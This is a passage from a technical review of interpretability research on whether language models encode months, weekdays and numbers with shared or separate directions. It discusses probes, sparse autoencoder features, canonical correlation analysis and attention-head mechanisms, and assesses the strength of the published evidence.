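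The eight failures were January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. The probe was therefore right for ten of the twelve months, with October counting as 0 and November as 1. If months and numbers had perpendicular codes, every month would get the same scores and so the same digit, which could be right for at most two months. Getting ten right is strong evidence that the two position codes overlap. Getting four of the seven weekdays right is weaker evidence, though a constant answer would get only one right.

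The probe can't measure how large the overlap is, because a readout can transfer even between almost perpendicular planes, as in the earlier example of the tilted circle. The result is therefore compatible with Singh's finding that, in a different model, the directions for months and digits are nearly perpendicular.

Gould and colleagues also looked for last-digit features using a sparse autoencoder trained mostly on number tokens. For each number, they found the dictionary entry whose removal most lowered the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to have the same most important entry. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the most common one. Averaging these entries over 100 training runs gave ten vectors, f₀ to f₉, which they call mod-10 features because a number's last digit is its remainder after dividing by ten. These features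 were similar to the probe's directions for the same digits, with an average cosine of 0.71.

They then used the features to edit tokens. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", they computed

h(fifth) − k f₅ + k f₇,

where *k* depends on how strongly f₅ is present in the vector. The successor head then gave its highest score among the ordinals to "eighth", as it should for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits towards smaller digits did much worse, partly because the successor head favours later items in a sequence.

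The same edit doesn't work equally well in every sequence, as it would if the position part were identical in all of them. Months needed edits twice as strong as the other sequences did, and the features couldn't steer weekdays or letters at all. January and December, which the probe also got wrong, don't seem to have a matching feature. The head treats f₁ as November and f₂ as February. These results suggest that months share part of the numbers' code, while weekdays and letters share much less of it.

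The part that transfers is also tied to base ten. When Gould and colleagues trained similar probes for other remainders, one for division by 12 identified eight of the twelve months, and one for division by 7 identified no weekdays. Feucht and colleagues later found base-ten features in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B that also affect answers about months, weekdays and hours.

### Reusing directions between number tasks

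A stricter test of shared directions is to use directions learned from one task to change the model's answer in another. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) did this for numbers in *Beyond the Readout*, using Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts both text and images. The model solved addition and subtraction problems, each given either as text or as an image of the text. For each of these four conditions, the researchers learned a 22-dimensional subspace of the activations. When they replaced the part of an activation inside this subspace with the same part from another problem, the model usually gave the other problem's answer.

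They then used each subspace in a different condition, without adjusting it. A score of 0 means the subspace did no better than a random one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as the condition's own subspace. The average score was 0.77 between addition and subtraction in the same format, but only 0.53 between text and images with the same operation. So even when a single model handles the same numbers, the directions are mostly shared between the two operations but much less between the two formats.

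We should expect less sharing between months and numbers. Every condition in this study ended with the model about to write a digit, and Juan and colleagues found that the learned subspaces overlapped strongly with the directions the model uses to choose digits. Some of the sharing between conditions could therefore come from the fact that they all call for a digit. A question about months calls for a different kind of token, so months and numbers would not share directions for this reason.

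### Sinusoidal codes for numbers

More recent work claims that number codes are universal, but not always in the sense of sharing directions. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) studied the input embeddings (the fixed vectors that tokens have before the first layer) of models with a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. A probe built from sine waves recovered the integers with very high accuracy and consistently did better than the other probes tested, including an ordinary regression.

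Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this to later layers and ordinary sentences with a stricter probe. For an activation *h* and a candidate value *r*, the probe computes

score(r) = Σₖ aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖ r) (wₖ · h).

Each direction *w*ₖ reads one value from the activation. That value sets the strength of a sine wave over all the candidates, with frequency *f*ₖ, starting phase φₖ and amplitude *a*ₖ. Training sets all of these quantities. The probe's answer is the candidate where the sum of the waves peaks.

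The researchers tested this probe and an earlier sinusoidal one on six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, using text from sources including recipes, medical codes and word problems. In most cases the probes identified more than 90% of numbers held out from training. A probe fitted on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well on the other layers, except the first and last. This is evidence of shared directions, because the same *w*ₖ identified numbers at different depths.

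Between models, "universal" has to mean something weaker, since the directions of one model have no counterpart in another. Štefánik and colleagues used RSA to compare the number embeddings of eight models and found that they agreed more than the embeddings of 1,000 random tokens did. They also found that the 63 strongest wave frequencies were the same in every model, but they chose 63 because it was the largest number for which this held. The lower agreement for random tokens at that cutoff is more convincing than the perfect match.

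### The test on weekdays and months

Štefánik and colleagues also applied the sinusoidal probe to weekdays, months and the number words "one" to "ten". For each item in a list, they fitted the probe on the other items and used it to predict the position of the one left out. An ordinary classifier can't predict a position that never appeared in its training data, but the sinusoidal probe can because its waves also pass through that position.

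In each of the six models, the new probe placed six of the seven weekdays and eleven of the twelve months correctly. The earlier sinusoidal probe placed three to seven weekdays and five to ten months correctly. These are the best results for each probe, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The new probe's only errors were Monday and January, the first items in their lists. Reversing the lists moved the errors to Sunday and December, which suggests that they come from how the probe handles position zero rather than from the words themselves.

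The result shows that weekdays and months have the same form of code as numbers, in which sine waves represent position, but not that all three share the same code. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a new probe to each list without using numbers, so six weekdays determined the directions and frequencies for predicting the seventh. The probes could predict just as accurately if weekdays, months and numbers lay in three perpendicular subspaces.

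Even the common form may not be specific to numbers. The random walks discussed earlier also have components shaped like cosine waves, so a sinusoidal probe could probably place many of the interior items of any list that changes as smoothly. If the probe is detecting a code that originates with numbers, it is also puzzling that in most models it placed only five to eight of the ten number words correctly, a lower share than for months.

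An analyst could test for a common code by fitting the probe on numbers and keeping its directions, frequencies, phases and amplitudes fixed. Subtracting the average month vector and adding the average vector for 1 to 12 would remove the offset between the domains. If months and numbers share a code, the probe should then decode March as 3 without further training. Gould and colleagues' last-digit probe comes closest to this test, but they ran it only on single tokens near the input of one model from 2023, and it can't distinguish January from November because 1 and 11 end in the same digit.

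## The view that domains share an arrangement in separate directions

A model could link March with 3 even if it stores months and numbers in separate subspaces. If the items are arranged alike in both, a simple linear map carries one set onto the other. The two circles in perpendicular planes fit this description exactly. Hu and colleagues defend this view for numbers, arguing that a model reuses the relations between them across tasks while the vectors themselves change.

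The usual argument for separate subspaces is that they prevent interference. To work out what month comes six months before August, a model may have to hold both a 6 and an 8 in one activation. If both values lay along the same directions, their vectors would add up, and the activation would be the same as for eight months before June, even though the first answer is February and the second is October. If the subspaces are perpendicular, each value can be read separately and identified as the month or the number of months to subtract. The drawback is that a mechanism for numbers no longer works on months unless something in the model translates between the subspaces.

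### The same numbers in different tasks

Hu and colleagues studied the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with further training on mathematics. They wrote five sentences for each task. The tasks cover counting ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, addition, multiplication, the number before or after another, and odd or prime numbers. For each sentence, they took the activation at the number, three quarters of the way through the model.

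They first used Procrustes analysis to check whether the numbers keep the same layout. The disparity, which is the squared mismatch left after the best shift, rotation and change of size, averaged about 0.010. Shuffling the numbers raised it to between 0.077 and 0.273, or 8 to 27 times as much.

The shuffled values are also quite low. If each table had a total size of 1, as is usual, the shuffled values would correspond to Procrustes scores of 0.85 to 0.96, compared with 0.995 for the correct pairing. Nine points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions fit one another fairly well in any order, so the gap between true and shuffled pairings is more informative than the near-perfect fit. The paper is also unclear about which tables the average compares, because it describes the disparity as between tasks but concludes from it that different model families share a layout.

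For Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues measured how much of the variance in one task's activations lies along another task's leading PCA directions. This overlap was mostly below 0.2. The main exception was between naming the next number and naming the previous one, where it was 0.36 to 0.42. Yet the mean canonical correlation between tasks, computed with SVCCA, was typically 0.80 to 0.90. The view predicts this combination of high correlation and low overlap.

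However, the low overlap may come partly from the wording of the sentences, which differs from task to task and may move activations along different directions in each. The researchers used individual activations without averaging over the five sentences. Suppose the activations for different numbers varied along identical directions in two tasks, but these directions accounted for only a fifth of the variance in each, and the wording accounted for the rest in unrelated directions. The overlap would then be 0.2, even though the number directions were identical. Averaging each number's activations over the same five sentences first would remove most of this problem.

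### How much the canonical correlations show

The canonical correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 are hard to judge because Hu and colleagues don't state how many components they kept, only that it was the average number needed to explain 95% of the variance in each task. They also report no shuffled baseline for SVCCA, although they did shuffle the numbers for the Procrustes analysis.

Each task has 45 activations, because each of nine numbers appears in five sentences. These would amount to nine distinct points if the wording made no difference, and could count as 45 if it made a large and independent difference. The table shows the mean canonical correlation to expect between two unrelated datasets in each case.

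| Independent rows | Components per task | Mean canonical correlation in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 45 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 45 | 32 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 38 | 0.89 |

With nine independent rows, six or seven components would produce the reported range by chance, and capturing 95% of the variance could easily require that many. With 45 independent rows, it would take 32 or more components to produce the same range by chance. The real data lie somewhere between these cases, so the published figures could be far above chance or no better than chance.

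The differences between tasks are more convincing evidence of shared structure. Every pair of tasks had the same number of components, so chance alone should give every pair about the same score. But the tasks about odd and prime numbers scored lower than the others, which suggests that the others share something, possibly just the order of the numbers.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the lower scores for odd and prime numbers point to additional, possibly nonlinear structure. A simpler explanation is that these sentences involve a property, such as being odd, that the other tasks don't require. CCA would then find less shared structure, even if everything in the model were linear.

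A later study by the same researchers suggests how complicated the map between contexts must be. Hu and colleagues moved about 1,000 words from a neutral prompt to prompts about, for example, feelings or perception, and measured how each word's activation changed. The changes typically deviated from their average direction by about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas a uniform shift would have moved every word in the same direction. A common shift therefore explains much but not all of the change, and subtracting each context's mean would not make the tables identical.

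### Water and temperature

The number tasks always involve the same nine items, so comparing different kinds of items would be a stronger test of the view. Cowley, Lau and colleagues did this in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*. Using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, they compared states of water, such as ice and boiling water, with temperatures in Celsius.

Each concept was represented by a steering vector, which is the average activation over texts that express the concept minus the average over matching texts that don't. The Celsius texts were short, fixed sentences that differed only in the number, so the comparison is close to one between water words and numbers. This makes it one of the published comparisons most similar to one between months and numbers.

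Cowley and colleagues compared differences between two concepts in the same domain, which they call moves. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Subtracting one concept's vector from the other's removes whatever the two concepts have in common, such as being about water. The 18 water words formed three series from colder to warmer, which gave 49 moves. The researchers measured the cosine distance between every pair of moves within each domain, then checked whether the distances fell in the same order in both domains.

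At layer 10, the rank correlation was 0.62. With the water words shuffled, it averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 only 5% of the time.

The shuffled average is well above zero because many moves share a concept. If all the concept vectors were perpendicular and equally long, two moves that start from the same concept would have a cosine of 0.5, and two moves with no common concept would have a cosine of 0. This pattern appears in both domains however the words are matched to temperatures. Comparing the concept vectors directly, without moves, gave a correlation of 0.33 against a shuffled average of zero.

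Matching moves pointed in quite different directions, with a mean cosine of only 0.07 between a water move and its Celsius counterpart. Fahrenheit gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.62 and a cosine of 0.08. The correlation was also clearly above the shuffled values at all nine layers tested, and in two much larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

Cowley and colleagues also looked for shared entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" had none of their 20 strongest entries in common. But of the seven phrases such as "cold water" and "hot water", six shared a general temperature entry with their Celsius counterparts. Such an entry could mark the topic without distinguishing hot from cold.

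The result is good evidence that the two domains have partly similar arrangements, but the reason is less clear. The correlation was already 0.56 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. Like any full shuffle, the test also can't distinguish knowledge about temperature from a general resemblance between ordered scales. The study doesn't include another ordered scale, such as prices or years, as a control.

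### Why Cowley and colleagues did not fit a map

Cowley and colleagues chose not to test for a linear transformation between the two arrangements by fitting one, because fitted maps can show structure that isn't there when the data have many dimensions. With only 18 water words in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, some matrix would fit any pairing perfectly, even a wrong one, so a perfect fit would not be evidence about the model.

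Their rank correlation avoids the problem because it has no parameters to fit. It is also unaffected by any distortion that leaves the ranking of distances unchanged. They chose it because earlier work had found that the cosine distance between two distant concepts doesn't reliably track how different their meanings are, while the order of the distances does.

The conclusion is weaker, however, because a correlation of 0.62 leaves much of the arrangement unmatched and doesn't show that any particular linear map would take boiling water to 100 °C. Cowley and colleagues suggest that later studies could allow simple learned maps. A reasonable compromise would be a map between two or three components per domain, tested on items left out of the fit.

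### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues repeated the test on three metaphors that pair concepts from distant domains: war with argument ("attack" with "criticise"), food with ideas ("digest" with "comprehend"), and size with importance ("tiny" with "negligible"). The training texts used every word in its literal sense and never mixed the two sides of a metaphor.

In Gemma, all three metaphors scored above the shuffled values at all four layers tested. The results for war and argument and for size and importance also held at every layer in the two larger models. The food metaphor's result, however, lost significance at layer 10 without one pair, "swallow" and "accept", for which the steering vectors didn't work. It also failed at two of four layers in OLMo and one of four in Qwen.

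This result depends on using moves as the unit of comparison. When the researchers compared the concept vectors directly, only the size metaphor passed in Gemma. They conclude that moves remove unrelated meaning and so reveal the alignment. That is plausible, but the result is less secure than the temperature result, which appeared with both units.

The test on professions mostly failed. The researchers gave five professions the same six roles, such as practitioner, client and workplace, so that a doctor corresponds to a lawyer and a clinic to a law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions, medicine with dentistry and law with teaching, aligned better than chance. If no professions aligned and the ten tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level.

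Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are too similar to one another for the method to isolate their roles. The results for individual pairs don't clearly support this. Law and teaching are one of the most similar pairs by the average cosine between their vectors, yet they passed. Dentistry and real estate are the least similar pair, and they narrowly failed. Six roles may be too few, or models may not arrange professions by role. In either case, domains that people see as analogous don't always align.

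### Separate subspaces for other kinds of structure

Two more studies found domain-specific subspaces without comparing fixed lists of words. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions, such as "The ball is left of the plane", and tried to recover the structure they described from the activations. The descriptions covered five domains: the order of mathematical variables, spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps and social interactions.

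Their polar probe is a linear map trained separately for each domain. In its output, the distance between two items shows whether they are related, and the direction from one to the other shows how. The researchers mapped the direction for each relation back into activation space and measured how much the directions from different domains overlapped.

In Llama 3 8B, the subspaces were largely disjoint, except for a pronounced overlap between spatial layouts and the order of variables. The variables have only one relation, greater or less than, so they contribute a single direction. The overlap means that much of this direction lies in the plane the model uses for left, right, above and below.

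Because these directions are learned in training, even two probes trained separately on the same domain might not match perfectly. Their overlap would be the natural upper limit for comparisons between domains, but the study doesn't report it. The order is also new in each text, since nothing in ordinary language makes *x* greater than *z*. A model may treat such temporary orders differently from the fixed order of the months.

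In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies, such as Osaka belonging to Japan and Japan to Eastern Asia. They trained linear maps from each item to its parent, with separate maps for places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. In four models, the maps relied on about 150 to 250 dimensions. The subspaces differed between domains, but the hierarchy had a very similar structure in each. Some similarity is expected because every map was trained to find an item's parent.

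### How attention heads can compare separate codes

Separate subspaces would be of little use if the model could never bring them together. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that does this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires comparing the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines.

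Each of these counts lies on a curve in activation space. For the current line, the average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The line width lies on a similar curve at the tokens that end earlier lines.

Certain attention heads rotate one curve onto the other before comparing them. A head compares the activation *x* at the current token with the activation *y* at an earlier token by computing

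score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y),

where W_Q and W_K are fixed matrices. The higher the score, the more the head attends to the earlier token. Because each side has its own matrix, *x* and *y* don't need to use the same directions.

The months and numbers in perpendicular planes make this easy to see. Let W_Q keep only the month plane, and let W_K keep only the number plane, each as a pair of coordinates. The score between month *i* and number *k* is then

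cos(30° × (i − k)),

which is highest when the two match. March attends most to 3, although the two vectors have a dot product of zero in the original space. If W_Q also turns the months by 30 degrees, the highest score moves to the next number, and March attends most to 4.

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use an offset of this kind. They align each character count with a slightly larger line width, so they attend strongly to the end of an earlier line when the current line is almost full. Several heads in the same layer use different offsets. One of these heads alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant values.

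This also suggests why models store quantities on curves. If each count were a position along a single line, the matrices could only stretch that line, and the score would rise steadily with both counts instead of peaking where they match.

In its later layers, the model has to determine whether the next word fits on the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The word fits if its length is no greater than the number of remaining characters, and a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a clear example of the interference argument because both values are character counts present at the same token.

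No published study appears to have found such a head for months and numbers. The mechanism may also be less common than one example suggests. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) looked for similar heads in three models, using tasks such as tracking brackets, indentation and positions in a table. Some heads rotated the curves strongly without lining them up coherently, so rotation alone does not show that a head compares two quantities.

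### Where the two views conflict

If the two views are taken strictly, the cosine between matching differences, such as March minus January and 3 minus 1, should be 1 if the domains share directions, as Gould and colleagues proposed, and 0 if their codes are perpendicular. For water and temperature, the mean cosine is 0.07, which rules out the strict form of shared directions.

The mean cosine of 0.07 between the two domains' moves doesn't rule out a small shared part. Water moves have a mean cosine of 0.16 with one another, and Celsius moves have 0.24, so each domain has a weak average direction from colder to warmer. If the 0.07 came entirely from these averages, the cosine between the two average directions would be about 0.33. That is far from parallel, but much higher than would be expected for unrelated directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

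The metaphors also show some sharing. For all three, at every layer tested in Gemma, the mean cosine between matching moves was higher than 95% of the shuffled values. These means were small, between 0.07 and 0.25, and Cowley and colleagues describe the moves as almost unrelated in direction. The largest values came from size and importance, which are both ordered scales.

The most direct evidence of separate directions for months and numbers comes from Singh, who fitted separate probes for the order of digits, months and adjectives of size in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosines between the probes' directions stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Singh concludes that the model gives each domain its own axis.

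With so few items, though, a probe's direction depends partly on the peculiarities of each item. Suppose months and digits shared exactly one direction for order, which held 2% of the variance in each domain, and everything else was specific to individual items. The smallest probes that fit the data perfectly would have a cosine of only about 0.17. If the shared direction held 10% of the variance, the cosine would be about 0.52. The order of the digits correlated at 0.81 with one of their main PCA components, so order probably accounts for more than 2% of their variance. Singh's result is therefore evidence against a strong common direction in this model, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

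Months are also a poor test of a straight axis for order, because December is next to January. Singh found that months followed such an axis much less closely than digits did, with a correlation of 0.41. Comparing digits with sizes avoids this problem, and those cosines were also below 0.2.

Both views can be right about different layers. Feucht and colleagues found only a noisy match between the vectors for weekdays and numbers at the input of Llama-3.1-8B, and at the output, Wednesday was most similar to 17. Yet swapping activations between weekday questions and sums gave consistent results, apart from the model's unusual numbering of the days. The model may therefore use separate codes for weekdays and numbers when reading and writing the words, but a common code for the calculation in between. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that when a prompt gave Gemma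 2 2B two categories with the same internal relations, the activations of corresponding items moved closer together towards the output.

Whether a model uses shared or separate directions can also depend on the token position. In a calendar question, the starting month and the number to be added first appear at different tokens, so they could share directions there without interfering with each other. Once the model has gathered both values at the last token, separate directions would prevent interference, as they do for the two character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Studies of the same model could therefore find sharing at the word "March" and separation at the end of the question.

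Different properties may also have different directions. In Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found that the direction separating odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for size. The direction for prime numbers was at 68.8 degrees to the size direction, probably because the primes below 10 are smaller on average than the composite numbers. If each task or domain uses a different mix of properties, their subspaces will differ even when they share some directions. Gould and colleagues' probe read the last digit, while Singh's read position along a straight line. Months and numbers could share the directions for one of these properties but not the other.

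## Whether a shared component encodes order, a cycle or digits

Even if CCA finds a component that months and numbers share, and it passes the checks for chance, the correlation doesn't show which property the component encodes. January and 1 could have similar scores because both come first, because both follow the last item of a cycle, because both are small, or because 1 ends in the digit 1 and the model treats January as 1. Each explanation predicts different scores for the twelve items, but some of the differences are small.

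### The scores each reading predicts

If the component encodes order, item *i* has the score *i*. If it encodes size on a compressed scale, the score is the logarithm ln *i*, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 6 to 12. The other two readings need two components each, because they put the items on a circle. For a yearly cycle, the scores are

cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12),

and for the last digit they are

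cos(2πi/10) and sin(2πi/10).

| Item | Order | Cycle, cosine | Cycle, sine | Compressed size | Digit, cosine | Digit, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 1.39 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 1.61 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 1.79 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
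| 7 | 7 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 1.95 | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.50 | −0.87 | 2.08 | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | −1 | 2.20 | 0.81 | −0.59 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.87 | 2.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.87 | −0.50 | 2.40 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2.48 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The signs of the scores and the starting angles of the circles are arbitrary, so the distances between items are more useful than the scores. The next table gives some of these distances as a share of the largest in each layout.

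| Pair | Order | Yearly cycle | Compressed size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 12 and 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

December and January are as far apart as possible under order or compressed size, but they are neighbours on the yearly cycle. They are also neighbours under the last-digit reading, because 12 ends in 2. To tell the yearly cycle from the last-digit circle, an analyst has to compare 12 with 2, or 11 with 1, which coincide only if the component encodes the last digit. Comparing the gaps at the two ends of the list separates order from compressed size, because on the compressed scale the gap between 1 and 2 is eight times the gap between 11 and 12.

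Correlations do not distinguish well between order, a cycle and digits. Order and compressed size correlate at 0.95 over the twelve items. If the months lay on the yearly circle and the numbers on the last-digit circle, CCA would give correlations of 0.985 and 0.91, even though the circles have different periods. This could easily happen in a real model, since Feucht and colleagues found a circle of months at the input token and base-ten features in the addition mechanism of Llama-3.1-8B.

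A component that separates odd from even items would be easier to interpret. Its scores alternate between −1 and 1, so they have a correlation of zero with the yearly cycle and only 0.14 with order. Language models represent whether a number is odd or even, but the calendar has no property that alternates through the whole year. Long and short months alternate only until July and August, which both have 31 days. Month scores that alternated from January to December would therefore be good evidence that the model uses its number code for months.

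### Testing named shapes against dates and durations

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared seven shapes directly. The shapes were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally distant clusters. Each shape has a formula for the distance between two items with labels yᵢ and yⱼ. For a line it is |yᵢ − yⱼ|, and for a logarithmic line it is |log yᵢ − log yⱼ|. For a circle with labels from 0 to 1, it is

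2 sin(π · min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|)).

The method turns these ideal distances into ideal positions, then fits a linear map *W* from the activations to the positions. It scores the map on items left out of the fit by computing the stress,

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

where *d* is the ideal distance and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. The researchers report −log S, so higher scores are better.

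Each prompt described three people doing the same thing at different times and ended with a question such as who did it first. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, calendar dates fitted a circle best. Durations and frequencies, such as "every 3 days", fitted a logarithmic line. Events of the twentieth century fitted a semicircle in the instruction-tuned models.

The shape also depended on the question. When Tiblias and colleagues kept the sentences about dates but asked who had done something in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters by season. An analyst who took month activations from such a prompt could find a shared component that only separates the seasons. The other question, which of three dates comes first in a year, produced a circle even though a line would be enough to answer it. The circle therefore probably reflects how the model stores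 dates in general, not what this question needs.

The best-scoring shape often scored only slightly higher than another. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, dates scored 2.81 for a circle and 2.74 for a semicircle, although a circle puts 31 December next to 1 January and a semicircle puts them at opposite ends. One reason is that the method looks for directions that produce a chosen shape, and a large activation space may contain directions for several shapes. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may keep more than one valid arrangement. But the scores dropped sharply when they shuffled the labels, so the method does not fit arbitrary labels equally well.

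The evidence for a logarithmic scale is weaker than the evidence for a circle. The durations came from a fixed list between one day and four years, with many short values and few long ones, so the labels were already spaced roughly logarithmically. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the compression. They did not test the numbers 1 to 12 as a separate domain, which would avoid the problem because those numbers are evenly spaced.

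Adding noise to the three-dimensional subspace for dates reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, while the same noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. The subspace therefore holds information that matters for the answer. But noise disrupts a linear encoding as much as a circular one, so this experiment can't show which one the model relies on.

### Ordered quantities without a simple curve

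Some ordered quantities don't form a simple shape. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examined four kinds of ordered quantity in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B: how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number in powers of ten. The researchers averaged the activations for each value, then counted how many PCA components they needed to explain 90% of the variance in those averages.

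Bracket depth and table columns needed one component in the middle and later layers. Indentation usually needed two or three, and table rows between one and four. Number size needed four or five, and its PCA plot showed no clear order from small to large. A linear readout could still predict number size for new examples, explaining 54% to 69% of the variance at its best layer. So these models have a direction for size, but it isn't among the most prominent, and keeping only two PCA components before CCA could discard it.

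Even the one-component results may not show a line. In the Gemma 2 2B layer that the study plots for brackets, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while depth 0 lies in a different direction, so most of the variance could come from the contrast between zero and all other values. The researchers also found four entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that were among the strongest for more than one task. All four mainly detected the value zero, and they describe these entries as marking the beginning of a structure.

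This suggests a fifth reading, in which a shared component only marks the first item, so January and 1 would get one score and all other items another. The absolute correlation of such a marker is 0.69 with the logarithmic scale but only 0.48 with order. An unusual first item can therefore make a logarithmic scale fit better than a line even if the remaining items are evenly spaced.

Singh found another example in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the digit 0 was so far from 1 to 9 that it dominated the first PCA component, and the order of the digits appeared in the second. Singh also trained small transformers to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order. In these models, the items formed a line with wide gaps at both ends and narrow gaps in the middle, whereas a logarithmic scale has wide gaps only at the start. Singh proves that equal gaps are optimal under simplified assumptions, but explains the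 wider gaps at the ends only informally.

The evidence for a straight order is weaker for months than for years. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how linearly models represent the parts of a date with how well they answer questions about time. Across languages, the relationship was usually strongest for years and weaker and more variable for months and days. This fits the idea that months are mainly cyclic, although the wording of months also varies more between languages than the wording of years.

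### Whether the points between weekdays have a meaning

A circle through twelve points also includes the positions between them, which may not mean anything. Gupta and colleagues doubt that they do for weekdays, because when they moved an activation around the circle, later layers responded in steps. They moved the activation at the weekday token in layer 2, along a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, seven eighths of the way through the model.

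They also computed how strongly a very small change at layer 2 affected the later activation. Changes along the curve had 3.7 times as large an effect between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. By that criterion, the seven weekday positions would be typical of ordinary text and the positions between them would not.

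When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at layer 28 instead, the output changed smoothly. They argue that this explains the smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues, who also edited activations close to the output. At that depth, a gradual change in the activation translates almost directly into a gradual change in the probabilities of the weekday names.

Time of day did little to fill the gaps between weekdays, even though late Monday is close to Tuesday. In sentences that gave both a clock time and a weekday, later times shifted the activation towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along a separate early-to-late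 direction changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of them rather than falling in the gap between them. It moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain. The distance from the centre therefore seems to carry information about confidence, which an analyst would miss by recording only the angle.

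These tests are good evidence against a continuous weekday variable in the early layers. The sensitivity test is the weakest of them, because nobody has established that low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. Weekday names are also discrete words, so dates or colours might behave differently. For months, the safest conclusion from a good cosine fit is that the twelve items form a cycle. The fit doesn't show that a score halfway between March and April means the end of March.

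### Why single components can mislead

So far, the readings assume that the analyst can interpret each canonical component separately. This fails when two correlations are equal. In the singular value decomposition K = L D Mᵀ, let the first two columns of *L* and *M* have the same correlation ρ. If we rotate both pairs of columns by the same matrix *R*, their contribution to *K* is

(LR)(ρI)(MR)ᵀ = ρ L R Rᵀ Mᵀ = ρ L Mᵀ,

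which is what it was before. Every rotation is an equally good solution. For two matching circles, the first component could contrast January with July or April with October, and the software's choice between them has no meaning.

Nearly equal correlations cause almost the same problem. Suppose the true correlations are 0.97 and 0.95, and noise adds 0.01 to each of the two off-diagonal entries of *K*. The components then rotate by an angle θ given by

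tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (0.97 − 0.95) = 1,

so θ is 22.5 degrees. If the correlations were 0.95 and 0.75, the same noise would rotate them by only about 3 degrees.

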